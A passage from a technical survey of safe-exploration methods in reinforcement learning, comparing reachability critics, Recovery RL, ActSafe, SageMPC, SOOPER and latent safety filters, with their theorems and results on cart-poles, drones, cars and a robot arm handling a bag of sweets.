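The rule for training this critic comes from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Dongjie Yu and three colleagues, who distinguish states that are safe now from states that can stay safe. A drone 20 centimetres above its minimum height and falling at 4 metres per second still has a positive $q$, but it may be falling too fast to stop in time. The *feasible set* contains the states from which some policy can stay safe forever. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes finding the largest such set as the main challenge for this approach.

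An ordinary critic adds up values over time, which lets good moments make up for bad ones. Safety values of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.9 have a higher average than 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, although only the first sequence includes a failure. The reachability critic keeps the lowest value instead. After a move to state $x'$, training pulls its estimate for the previous state and action towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,q(x') + \gamma\,\min\{q(x'),\, V(x',a')\},$$

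where $V$ is the critic's own estimate and $a'$ is the safety policy's next action. The original papers count danger as positive, so they have a maximum where this formula has a minimum. If $V(x',a')$ is lower than $q(x')$, something worse lies ahead, and the update passes that warning back to the earlier state.

Discounting makes the critic's warning weaker the further away a failure is. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.5 until a sudden failure brings it to 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, even a perfectly trained critic would give a value of about 0.32 a hundred steps before the failure. The value would fall below 0.1 only in roughly the last 20 steps.

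In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out other weaknesses in the 2022 method. It counts only the worst moment, so a policy gets no credit for becoming safer at every other moment. The agent can also accumulate any number of violations smaller than the worst one, and once outside the feasible set, it is not guaranteed to return even when it could. The method also applies only when both movement and policy are deterministic. Ganai and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any future violation and minimise the total discounted cost where a violation is likely. In a simulated button-pressing task, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward than theirs but had more than three times the violations.

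These objections apply less to the cart-pole and the drone. The first violation ends the episode, so small violations cannot accumulate, and the time critic credits the safety policy for returning to a safe posture. Ganai and colleagues also leave controlling violations during training to future work, so their method is not an alternative for an agent that must explore safely. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) still uses the reachability formulation, and cites as an advantage that it separates pursuing reward inside the feasible set from recovering outside it.

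### Planning for the worst tenth

Both critics predict a distribution of outcomes. Each critic has five networks, and each network represents the distribution with 25 values. The switch uses the average of the worst 10 per cent.

Suppose the safety policy recovers in 20 steps nine times out of ten and needs 200 steps the other time. The average is 38 steps, but the average of the worst tenth is 200, and a designer who wants no mistakes at all has to plan for 200. However, the predicted worst tenth reflects only the variation the critics have learned. In situations that were rare in pretraining, the whole predicted distribution can be wrong, including its worst tenth.

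### Two thresholds for the switch

The main version of the switch measures risk as the number of steps to recovery. If the reachability critic predicts a safety value below 0.1, the switch sets the risk to 500 steps, the length of a full episode, and the safety policy takes over.

Otherwise, two thresholds determine which policy has control. On the cart-pole, the safety policy takes over when recovery would need more than 70 steps, and hands back control when it would need 30 or fewer. At 51 steps, as in the illustration above, whichever policy has control keeps it. This gap gives the safety policy time to steady the pole properly before the goal policy resumes. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

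The two tests evaluate different actions. Before handing back control, the switch evaluates the goal policy's proposed action. While the goal policy is in control, the published algorithm evaluates only the safety policy's action, to check whether the safety policy could still recover if it took over now. Because the algorithm doesn't check the goal policy's next action, the threshold has to leave room for at least one bad action.

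At first the goal policy acts almost at random, so the safety policy generates most of the data. The goal policy can still learn from this data through *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a position the agent reached as if it had been the target. Learning from another policy's actions can make an agent overrate actions it has rarely tried. To counter this, the goal policy has its own critics, 50 on the cart-pole and 10 on the drone, and uses the lowest of their estimates.

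### Results on the cart-pole and the drone

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compared the method with a standard goal-reaching algorithm that ignores safety.

| | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of pretraining | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Steps of exploration | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Runs | 12 (4 safety policies, 3 runs each) | 9 (3 safety policies, 3 runs each) |
| Most mistakes in one run | 27 | 7 |
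| Goals reached | about 70%, against 98% for the baseline | close to the baseline, but more variable |

Some runs had no mistakes. Episodes last 500 steps unless a mistake ends them, so the worst cart-pole run had a mistake in about 2.7 per cent of its episodes, and the worst drone run in about 0.35 per cent. The baseline made far more mistakes on both tasks, but it has no protection, so the comparison cannot show whether this method is safer than other safe methods. *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed* (2025), the conference version of the paper, concludes that the method prevents "most of the mistakes", which fits the figures.

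The lower success rate on the cart-pole comes from goals near the ends of the track, where the safety policy keeps stopping the cart before it arrives. The farthest goals are 2.16 metres from the centre, which gives a safety value of exactly 0.1, the point at which the switch intervenes. On the drone task, the farthest goals have a value of about 0.13, which may partly explain why it lost less coverage. The safety policy also keeps control most of the time if a cart starts too close to the limit.

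The mistake counts leave out all failures during pretraining. The agent also explored in the same simulated systems where the safety policy had trained, so the experiments do not show what happens when a real drone behaves differently from its simulator.

### Removing the reachability critic and moving the thresholds

Designers can use the reachability critic to train the safety policy, to operate the switch, or both. On the cart-pole, using it for both gave the fewest mistakes and the best coverage. On the drone, using it only in the switch gave the fewest mistakes, at most 7 in a run compared with at most 10 when it was used for both, but reached fewer goals. Using it only in training was second best for safety on the cart-pole and worst on the drone. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues recommend using it for both by default.

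A switch that relied on the reachability critic alone made a very large number of mistakes on the cart-pole. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that discounting weakens the critic's warnings of distant failures, so the switch may act too late to keep the pole from falling.

The choice of thresholds had a large effect on the cart-pole.

| Safety policy takes over above | Hands back control at | Mistakes | Goals reached |
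|---|---|---|---|
| 70 steps | 70 steps | Very many | More than with 70 and 30 |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | At most 27 in a run | About 70% |
| 30 steps | 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |

One setting produced no mistakes, but the agent learned little with it. The opposite happened on the drone, where equal thresholds of 10 steps were safest and thresholds of 20 and 10 made the flight much less stable. There seems to be no general rule for choosing the pair. The designers found good values by running the exploration phase and counting mistakes, which an operator with a single real drone could not do.

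### Why the remaining mistakes happened

With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake on the cart-pole happened while the safety policy was in control. The switch had detected the danger but acted too late for the safety policy to recover.

In a failed episode that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues present as typical, the five time critics disagreed strongly before the mistake. The networks start from different random values and train on the same data, so they tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. Large disagreement therefore suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The disagreement also rose and fell as control passed between the two policies. The goal policy has different aims and takes the cart into states that the safety policy seldom visited during training.

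The results also depended heavily on which safety policy the run used. The four cart-pole policies were trained with the same procedure but different random seeds. One had no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst had more than 25 in a run. The 12 runs are therefore closer to four independent tests than to twelve, and a designer who trained one safety policy would not know beforehand whether it was good.

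The paper suggests making the switch respond to disagreement between critics, rewarding the agent in pretraining for visiting states where the critics disagree, or continuing to train the safety policy during exploration. It does not test any of these ideas. Continued training would mean learning from the real system near its limits, where collecting data is dangerous.

### Recovery RL: the same split in 2020

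Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, had already used one policy for the task and another for getting out of danger. Their safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. It needs only a yes-or-no label for each state, with no measure of distance from failure:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(x,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,E[Q_{\text{risk}}(x',a')],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. When the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is a *safety filter*, a rule that lets a proposed action through when it is judged safe and otherwise replaces it.

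If a violation is certain $k$ steps from now, the critic's estimate is $\gamma^k$. One navigation task used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. Since 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26, the filter could react at most five steps before a violation. In a maze task with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, it could react at most two steps before. A higher discount gives earlier warning, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, high risk estimates spread to so many states that the critic could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

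The critic and the recovery policy learn first from recorded violations, which the experimenters produced by steering the agent into obstacles. For a surgical robot that worked from camera images, 649 of the 6,000 recorded transitions included a violation. The method therefore moves many failures to a supervised stage, where a person can limit the damage. Both components then keep learning while the task policy explores. In a simulated task of pulling a block from among others without toppling them, leaving out the early training made results much worse, while stopping the later updates did much less harm. This result supports training a safety policy in advance, but it gives less support to the proposal to fix the policy's gaps by further training.

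If the agent carries out a replacement action and the task policy learns only from that action, the policy never learns the result of its own proposal and may keep making the same unsafe one. Recovery RL instead records each outcome as if the agent had carried out the proposed action. Without this change, the agent rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and about three times as high on the surgical robot, with three runs per method. The ratio is of little use for judging a system that must never fail, since a method with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about the same as one with 10 successes and 1 violation.

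The recovery policy was already active in 83 to 86 per cent of violations in the maze that gave the agent its exact position, and in 95 to 98 per cent in the block task. This matches the later finding on the cart-pole. Adding a moving obstacle to the block task reduced the figure to 55 or 27 per cent, depending on the type of recovery policy. On the surgical robot it was zero, which means the critic missed the danger in every violation and a better recovery policy would not have prevented them. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor when the critic detects danger but recovery is hard to learn.

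### A guide trained without a task

A safety policy that only returns to a safe posture does nothing to help the agent find its goals. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a *guide* that also explores. It learns in a controlled environment that gives a cost signal for unsafe events but no task reward. They reward it for varied actions and for moving far at each step, while limiting its expected cost. When the task becomes known, a new policy, the *student*, learns to perform it with the guide's help, and the same guide can help many students.

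The student earns extra reward for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this bonus rises when the student breaks the safety limit and falls when it behaves safely, so the student imitates the guide when it is unsafe and concentrates on the task once it is safe. In the version that worked best, the student begins each episode, and the guide takes over from the first unsafe event until the episode ends.

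The guide therefore acts only after something has gone wrong. According to the paper's abstract, violations are not allowed once the task is known. But the paper's formal constraint limits only the expected cost of an episode, as in a constrained Markov decision process, so the method still allows some violations.

Yang and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one. Both environments must have the same actions, and the real one's cost limit must be at least as high. The guide may observe less than the student (for example, hazards but not goals), but any two real situations that look the same to the guide must have the same expected future cost, whatever policy the agent follows.

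They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks with ten runs each. Only two methods kept the average cost within the limit throughout training: the guide with the takeover rule, and one that relied on an expert already trained on the target task. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on. Continuing to train a pretrained policy on the new task did not solve the problem, which supports keeping the guide and the student separate. Exploration was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn a safe policy that performed the task well. The student did learn such a policy when it collected all the data itself, but it broke the limit early in training.

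These results do not count the guide's own early violations. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) studies the stricter problem in which the agent must satisfy the cost limit with high probability in every episode, even before it knows the reward. Its method requires a safe baseline policy from the start, similar to the controller that García and Fernández's PI-SRL requires. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training in a controlled environment, but they acknowledge that if the costs or the agent's movements differ in the real environment, the guide may have no useful safety information to pass on.

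## When the dynamics must be learned too: ActSafe and predictive control

A policy trained in a simulator may be unsafe on a real machine that moves differently. The agent then has to learn the machine's *dynamics*, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action, while operating it. SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the agent knows this rule, and Safe Stochastic Explorer assumes that it knows the transition probabilities. A rover that cannot predict how far a command will carry it on sand gains little from a certified route, because the rover may stray from it.

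### How small errors grow along a plan

To plan with a learned model, the agent predicts one step, predicts the next step from that prediction, and so on. Each step adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. Suppose the model is never wrong by more than $e$ over a single step, and the same action can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L_f$. If $g_h$ is the gap between the predicted and the real position after $h$ steps, then

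$$g_{h+1} \le L_f\,g_h + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_h \le e\,(1 + L_f + L_f^2 + \dots + L_f^{h-1}).$$

The table shows the largest possible gap, in centimetres, when the one-step error is 2 centimetres.

| Steps ahead | $L_f = 0.9$ | $L_f = 1.0$ | $L_f = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 20 | 51.9 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 40 | 373 |

A route planned half a metre from the edge of a crater is safe for 20 steps in the first two cases, but for only nine in the third. A balanced pole behaves like the third case, because a small increase in its lean soon grows into a large one. A controller that steers back towards the planned path can lower the factor.

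The agent can also measure its real position after each step and plan again from there, which resets the gap to zero. But before each step, it still needs to know that it will have a safe way to continue afterwards, and it has to predict that continuation too.

### Pessimism over every plausible model

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present an algorithm for an agent that knows which states are dangerous but not how its actions move it. The real system follows

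$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is unknown and $w_t$ is random noise. A known cost function $c$ scores each state and action. ActSafe uses the constrained Markov decision process, so the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c$, has to stay within a budget $d$.

After each episode, the agent updates a statistical model that predicts the next state with a mean $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$. A candidate $f$ counts as plausible if it stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean everywhere, for this episode's model and all the earlier ones. ActSafe judges a policy $\pi$ by the worst of these candidates:

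$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of plausible models.

Suppose the budget is 25 and only three models are plausible. They predict costs of 10, 14 and 18 for policy A, and 3, 5 and 30 for policy B. Policy B has the lower average cost, but the third model puts it over the budget, so the agent may use only policy A. If further data rule out that model, the agent may also use policy B.

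The certified set therefore contains policies instead of states, and it grows by a rule similar to SafeMDP's Lipschitz rule. A policy $\pi$ is certified if $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$ for some already certified policy $\pi'$, where $D$ bounds the change in cost when the agent switches from one policy to the other. In the example, policy A has a worst-case cost of 18, so every policy within a distance of 7 from A is also certified.

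### Exploration without an outside goal

ActSafe works in two stages. In the first, it ignores the task and picks the certified policy that should pass through the states and actions where the model is least certain:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\,\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\, E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert\sigma_{n-1}(x_t, \pi(x_t))\rVert\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the certified set and $T$ is the episode length. The second maximum lets the agent plan its exploration with the most favourable plausible model, while the safety test uses the least favourable one. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent moves to the second stage and maximises the task reward within the certified set.

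In the first stage, the agent chooses targets based on its own uncertainty, without a proposer. As with SafeMDP, much of what it learns may be irrelevant to the task. But a dynamics model is easier to reuse than a map. Once a rover has learned how its wheels behave on sand, it can apply that knowledge wherever there is similar sand.

### ActSafe's theorem

The theorem requires the dynamics and the cost to be Lipschitz, the policies to be continuous, and the noise to be Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Each component of $f^*$ must have a norm of at most $B$, the same kind of roughness limit that GoOSE places on the safety function. The agent must also start with at least one policy whose expected cost is within the budget.

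Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses satisfies $J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d$. After $n^*$ episodes, the agent can also find a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal{R}^\epsilon_H(\mathcal{S}_0)$, the set of policies that a cautious learner could certify in $H$ rounds of expansion if it knew costs to an accuracy of $\epsilon$. The number $n^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

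$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{K\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\gamma_{n}$ again measures how much the data can reveal and $K$ collects the remaining constants. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

That sixth power comes from the compounding of errors. As and colleagues prove that for any plausible model $f$,

$$|J_c(\pi,f) - J_c(\pi,f^*)| \le T\,C_{\max}\,E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_{n-1}\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(x_t,\pi(x_t))\rVert}{\sigma}\Big],$$

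where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound contains no powers of $L_f$, so it avoids the explosive growth in the last column of the table. It can do this because the noise blurs the next state. If two models predict next states much closer together than the noise level, the agent is almost equally likely to land in any given place under either model, and the expected future costs are almost the same. The division by $\sigma$ means that the bound becomes weaker as the system becomes quieter.

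The bound still requires a very accurate model. With four state variables, a $\beta$ of 2 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the right-hand side is $6T^2$ times the ratio of model uncertainty to noise. The bound therefore guarantees a prediction of an episode's cost to within 1 only if the uncertainty is below 1/600 of the noise level for a 10-step episode, and below 1/6,000,000 for a 1,000-step episode.

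As in any constrained Markov decision process, the safety guarantee covers only the expected cost, whereas GoOSE's covers every state the agent visits.

### ActSafe's tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and camera images

In the tests closest to the theory, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up. On the pendulum, the agent incurred a cost when the angular speed exceeded 6, and the cost budget was zero. On the cart-pole, it incurred a cost when the cart was more than 0.5 units from the centre, and the budget was 0.75.

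ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint. This shows that pessimism kept the agent safe, though ActSafe performed the swing-up less well than the other two. The software approximated the worst plausible model by simulating a sample of trajectories and taking the one with the highest cost, so it could have missed a worse one.

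For tasks controlled from images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks. Each network compresses the images into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. ActSafe uses the disagreement between the networks as its measure of uncertainty, and the agent adds a multiple of it to the predicted cost. The theory would prescribe this multiple, but in the experiments the designers chose it.

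Networks with random starting weights cannot predict danger, so every method in these tests had a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. The warm-up was 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but it lasted 200 full episodes. A team with one rover could not risk that many episodes without a safety requirement, and would need a simulator or supervised trials instead.

After the warm-up, the budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. On three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tests, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three earlier methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. In harder versions of the tasks, where the agent received little or no reward until it was close to its target, As and colleagues report a single violation, on the GotoGoal task.

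These figures use a different definition of a violation from the earlier sections. After each round of training, the experimenters estimated the cost by averaging 50 episodes, and counted a violation if the average exceeded 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent could be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of its steps and still have no violations.

ActSafe's safety depended on the optimiser as well as the model. ActSafe uses a log-barrier method, which adds a penalty that rises without limit as a policy approaches the budget. With a more common method in its place, the agent no longer stayed within the budget throughout learning, even with the same warm-up data. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment before the experimenters changed the motor gearing and the floor's damping. Without the log barrier and pessimism, it did not always adapt safely.

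Safety constraints sometimes sped up learning. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe needed one million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because OPAX also explored unsafe regions that were irrelevant to the task.

### SageMPC: planning with a way back

In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in an algorithm called SageMPC. The agent knows its dynamics exactly and has to learn the safety function $q$ from noisy readings, which is the reverse of ActSafe. SageMPC is closer to GoOSE, but it works in continuous space with machines that have momentum and a limited turning circle.

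Momentum makes the return condition harder to meet. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the certified ground ahead is only 8 metres long, the car is already in trouble, although its present position is safe. SageMPC therefore accepts a plan only if

$$l_n(x_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every planned state } x_k, \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_H \in \mathbb{X}_n,$$

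where $l_n$ is the lower confidence bound on $q$, $x_H$ is the last state of the plan and $\mathbb{X}_n$ is a set in which the agent can stay safely for as long as it likes. In the car tests, $\mathbb{X}_n$ contained every certified position at which the car could stand still, so a safe return could simply be a stop.

The agent takes its next reading halfway through the plan, then looks for a new plan from there without first completing the return. If it finds no better plan, the second half of the old one still leads to safety. The proof requires that the certified set never shrink, which holds if the agent always keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

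### How the goal chooses the readings

The operators supply a loss function, such as the squared distance to a hilltop. Before each reading, SageMPC computes two stopping places. The optimistic one has the lowest loss among the places that the agent could reach and return from if $q$ were as high as the data allow. The other has the lowest loss among the places already certified. If the certified place's loss is no higher than the optimistic one's, the agent drives there and stops. Otherwise, it considers the certified locations where the confidence interval is at least $\epsilon$ wide and takes a reading at the one nearest to the optimistic place.

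Each such reading reveals at least a minimum amount of information about $q$, and the total available is limited, so the search has to end. The number of readings is at most the largest $n^*$ for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{C}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the noise. GoOSE's limit also multiplies by the number of states, so it grows as the grid becomes finer, whereas this one does not depend on a grid. With high probability, the agent remains safe at every moment and ends at a place at least as good as any it could have certified to accuracy $\epsilon$.

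The theorem excludes machines that cannot approach a boundary and then retreat. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction. By the time it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision.

### SageMPC's tests on a simulated robot and car

The first tests used a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, with four runs of each task in each of ten environments. When the task was to explore as much as possible, all the versions stayed safe and covered the whole region they could safely reach. Replanning after each reading was faster than returning to the start each time. In the other task, the robot had to reach a goal, and where that was unsafe, it went as close as it safely could.

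A simulated car then drove through three environments without a violation. One was cluttered, one had a large obstacle that forced the car to explore almost everywhere, and one had an unreachable goal. The car took 146 readings in the environment with the large obstacle. The slowest plan was also computed there, and took 258.7 milliseconds on a laptop processor. That is slow for a fast vehicle, since a car at 10 metres per second covers 2.6 metres in that time.

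These conditions were favourable because the experimenters drew the random safety functions from Gaussian processes, which the agent also used to model them. The software departed from the theory in several ways. It allowed for about 1.7 standard deviations of uncertainty instead of the theorem's larger value, and checked safety only at separate points along each plan. It also used the latest bounds instead of the tightest so far, so a return path certified as safe could in principle lose that certification after a new reading.

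### Learning the dynamics without resets

ActSafe requires the system to be reset to an initial state at the start of each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), removes this requirement while learning the dynamics. The constraints are known, such as the positions of obstacles around a drone. Every plan must satisfy them and end in a safe set under every plausible model of the dynamics.

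Within these limits, the agent aims for a state that at least one plausible model predicts it can reach and where a measurement would be informative. The agent learns something either way, because it either gets the measurement or ends up somewhere else and finds that the model was wrong. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, though random noise limits how fine that accuracy can be. The agent cannot discover safe policies that it could reach only by first trying unsafe ones, just as GoOSE cannot cross an unsafe strip.

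### SOOPER: starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises ActSafe's separate exploration stage because it uses computation on a policy unrelated to the task, and because the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until the stage ends. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a *prior policy* that is safe but performs poorly, which designers can train in an imperfect simulator or from recorded data.

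A new policy proposes each action, and a safety filter checks it against what remains of the budget. The agent carries out the action $a_t$ if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\,Q_n(x_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and following the prior policy from then on. Otherwise, the prior takes over. Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 passes, and one with a cost of 7 does not. Unlike the switch that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used, SOOPER checks every proposed action before the agent takes it.

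The new policy trains inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated run ends whenever the filter would hand control to the prior, and the policy then receives the lowest plausible reward that the prior would earn from that point. If that reward is 40, the new policy learns to keep control when it can safely earn 55 and to hand over when it can earn only 30. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration during the task, so there is no separate exploration stage.

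Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove an upper bound on the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. Over $N$ episodes, the bound grows in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe's theorem does not bound the reward lost during exploration.

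In five simulated tasks, the experimenters trained the prior under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER satisfied its safety constraints throughout all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also satisfied them. It also satisfied the constraint on a cart-pole task controlled from small greyscale images, using a pretrained image-processing network.

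In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the car had real delays and its prior came from an imperfect simulator. But five repetitions on one course cannot establish a low failure rate, and the limit again applied to an average. The experiments did not compare SOOPER directly with ActSafe.

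### What each method must be given

| Method | What it learns | What it must know | Safe starting point | What the guarantee covers | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Dynamics | Cost function | At least one safe policy | Expected cost of each episode | Needed |
| SageMPC | Safety function | Exact dynamics | A set where the agent can stay safely | Every moment | Not needed |
| SageMPC's 2025 successor | Dynamics | Constraints | A set where the agent can stay safely | Every step | Not needed |
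| SOOPER | Dynamics | Cost function | A prior policy that is safe under every plausible model | Expected cost of each episode | Needed |

Like GoOSE, all four also need a limit on how rough the unknown function can be.

SOOPER has the most demanding starting requirement, because its prior policy must satisfy the constraint under every model that is plausible before learning begins, while ActSafe's first policy only has to be safe on the real system. A poor simulator leaves more models plausible, so the prior policy has to be more cautious, and if the simulator is very poor, there may be no policy that qualifies. SageMPC's requirement is much easier to meet, because a parked car is often safe. A drone in flight can't stop safely unless it can hover reliably, which already requires some knowledge of its dynamics.

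A rover on unmapped sand would have to learn both which ground is dangerous and how it moves over that ground. None of the four theorems covers this case as stated. ActSafe describes its assumption of a known cost function as made without loss of generality, presumably because a model could also learn to predict the cost. SOOPER's software learns the cost function along with the dynamics, but its proof assumes the cost function is known.

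## When safety must be judged from images or text

ActSafe and SOOPER can control a machine from camera images, but their guarantees assume that somebody has written a cost function. This is easy to do for a slope but very hard for an open bag of sweets, because no sensor measures how close the bag is to spilling, and a formula would have to describe the soft plastic, the gripper and every sweet inside. A person can, however, tell from a photograph whether the bag has spilled. *Latent safety filters* learn a safety value from yes-or-no judgements of this kind.

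Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed the method. In their main test, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles (small round sweets) without spilling any.

### From camera images to a safety value

Like ActSafe's networks, the method's *world model* predicts how a compressed description of the camera images will change after each action. An *encoder* produces this description, a set of numbers called a *latent state*, $z$. For the Skittles bag, an existing image network divided each picture into 256 patches and described each patch with 384 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next latent state from the last few latent states and the robot's actions. This second network learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts that kept the sweets in the bag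 and 150 of lifts that spilled them.

Nakamura and colleagues then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill. They trained a classifier to give a negative score to latent states from those images and a positive score to the rest. This score replaces the safety function $q$. But because yes-or-no labels don't record how close a state is to danger, the score may stay high until the first sweet falls out.

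The advance warning comes from a reachability calculation like the one used for the cart-pole and the drone. It gives $V$, the lowest score the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose someone has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. The sweets are still inside, so $q$ is 0.6, but every action now leads to a spill with a score of −0.8, so $V$ is −0.8. The software learns $V$ by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill real sweets at this stage.

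In a second task, run in simulation, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

The finished filter checks the proposer's actions 15 times a second. If the predicted next state has a $V$ above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the arm carries out the safest action it has learned. The proposer here outputs movements instead of a destination, and the filter needs no information about the proposer's goal.

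### Trials with a person and with imitation policies

One proposer was a person who steered the arm with a hand controller. Without the filter, the operator could lift the bag sharply by its closed end and spill the contents. The filter blocked the sharp lift, slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the operator held the bag by its open end. Nakamura and colleagues give no failure rate for these demonstrations.

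The other proposers were two *imitation policies*, neural networks that copy recorded human demonstrations. The weak one learned from 100 demonstrations of lifting a bag by its closed end. The experimenters had secretly sealed the bag, so the policy never saw that this grip causes spills. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the other lost 24 per cent of the bag's contents. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, but 15 runs leave the true failure rate very uncertain. The strong policy learned from careful lifts and spilled one sweet in total both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter does not hinder a competent proposer.

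In the block task, the latent safety filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 in 50 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a risk critic like the one in Recovery RL. It allowed 14 failures with a threshold of 0.1 and 11 with a threshold of 0.05, but the lower threshold left 35 runs unfinished. The latent safety filter finished every run that did not fail.

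### Safe outcomes that the model makes up

The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by replaying a dangerous lift with unfamiliar bags. The filter still worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model still predicted that they would move like a Skittles bag.

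In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The reachability calculation selects actions with safe predicted outcomes, so this error can cause it to treat driving into the forbidden area as a way to reach safety.

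Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that never turned right, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. A designer therefore can't assume that a filter will consistently be too cautious or too permissive outside its training data.

### How disagreement becomes a reason to stop

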